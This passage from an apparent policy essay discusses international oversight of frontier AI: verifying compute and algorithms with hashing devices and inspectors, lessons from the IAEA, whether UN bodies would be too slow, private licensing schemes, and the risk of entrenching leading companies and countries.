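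New algorithms are even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't stop researchers from improving their methods in a secret data centre and using them there. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on people to reveal such work, and a few loyal researchers could keep it secret for a long time.

### How inspectors could protect secrets

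A developer won't want a rival's inspectors to see its model, and the developer's government won't want the inspectors to steal it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this the transparency–security trade-off.

Cryptography can help inspectors check a developer's work without taking its data. A computer can turn any file into a short fingerprint called a hash. Altering the file changes the hash completely, and the file can't be reconstructed from the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and timestamp all the data going in and out of a data centre. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. If they later had doubts, the developer would have to show that its declared work produced data with the same hashes. Inspectors would still need other checks to establish whether the declared work was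 allowed.

Inspectors who have to rerun part of a job could use a small cluster that both sides had secured. Each side would also need to examine the equipment for hidden flaws, because a sensor could be used to spy.

Much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in it, but expect cheats to get around the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. AI Frontiers argues that governments needn't wait, since human inspectors could do the job now. That seems right for known laboratories, if each government accepts that the other will learn a good deal about its companies' work. Inspecting those laboratories wouldn't help find a hidden data centre, however.

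### The nuclear comparison

Accascina uses the IAEA to show that rivals can agree on inspection quickly. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA began in 1957. Accascina believes the system's design for the next 70 years was set in those four years.

The IAEA did not have strong inspections until 15 years after it opened. As Belfield notes, its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and in 1972 the IAEA published its model for comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. Inspection still had gaps after that. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), and North Korea left the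 treaty in 2003. The IAEA adopted broader inspection powers in 1997, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

Another problem with the comparison is that comprehensive safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five permanent members of the Security Council keep theirs. For AI, the leading countries are the ones that most need inspection. The early IAEA did not give the United States and the Soviet Union access to each other's weapons plants. The inspectors in Votkinsk and Utah arrived three decades later, under a treaty between the two governments. This history supports Accascina's idea of starting small, but not his suggestion that four years would be enough.

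The things inspectors would have to control are also different:

| Question | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, if they track it from the factory | No, copies are identical | No |
| Can a thief copy it? | No | Not without an advanced factory | Yes, like any file | Yes, by learning the idea |
| How much does a dangerous project need? | A fairly stable amount | Less each year | One copy | One good idea |

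*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" that ignored such differences would copy the agency's form without its basis for knowing what is going on. Belfield answers that training a frontier model is a very physical process. He projects that a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. His argument works for training but not once someone has stolen or published the weights, so a nuclear-style agency could supervise the making of frontier models much better than their spread.

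### Whether the UN would be too slow

Many critics of these designs doubt that 193 states could agree on rules before the technology changed. *International AI Institutions* reports the concern that bodies with broad membership move slowly and adopt only the weak rules that every member will accept, while clubs such as the G7 can act faster because their members already agree on more. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also doubt that a standards body could easily keep up with AI.

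However, not every decision would need all 193 states. A smaller board oversees the IAEA's work between its annual conferences, and technical staff could update tests without a new treaty. Oversight can also begin with a small group of states and let others join. In 1998, Canada and Norway began a network that grew to 11 committed states and had an outsized influence on issues such as landmines. Trager and colleagues recommend starting their certification scheme in a similar way.

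Networks of national institutes can adapt even faster, because their staff can change a test as soon as they find a flaw in it. These networks are probably the best place to develop evaluations. But a network limited to countries with testers leaves out most of the people who will use the models, and a network without China couldn't reassure anyone about Chinese development. Such a network could publish its methods and some of its results through the UN without giving every member a veto.

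### Whether national or private rules should come first

A government may prefer to learn how to regulate its own companies before it signs a treaty. Certification depends on this, since there would be nothing to certify without national rules. As another option, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government license several competing private bodies to oversee developers. A company that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models.

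Ball argues that competing bodies would adapt faster than a central regulator. He also proposes that they examine each company as a whole, including models it never sells, because thresholds for individual models go out of date. The United States may move partly in this direction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight.

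Such a body could hire specialists more easily than the UN, and its standards might later become international ones. But a private American inspector couldn't reassure a Chinese developer that its rivals had slowed down. The legal protection could also harm foreigners. If a criminal used an American model to rob a bank in Barbados, the bank might find it harder to sue the developer in an American court, although Barbados had no say in the arrangement. National and private rules are a sensible first step for testing and security, but they can't replace an agreement between governments when each side will accept a limit only if the other does.

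### Whether oversight would entrench the leaders

Oversight could also protect today's leading companies and countries from competition. A large developer can afford lawyers, audits and secure data centres more easily than a new one. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the proposals by Ho and colleagues, and two Microsoft employees helped write the certification plan. These affiliations don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give independent experts and countries without frontier companies real influence over the standards.

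The risk is greater under stricter designs. A UN evaluation unit would not exclude anyone from development, but a chip agreement could decide which countries may build frontier models. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would initially give its two most powerful members control of the rules. Countries that resent the privileges of the nuclear powers would have good reason to object.

Defenders can reply that the current system already favours the leaders. The United States can withhold chips and models without consulting anyone, and most countries couldn't afford a frontier training run even without a treaty restricting them. Rules that applied only to the largest runs would exempt smaller developers, and a cap on training would restrain the leaders most. Belfield's agency would also have to share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. For a country that can't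 build a frontier model, the value of joining depends heavily on whether that promise includes guaranteed access to chips and models, and whether the leaders could later withdraw that access.
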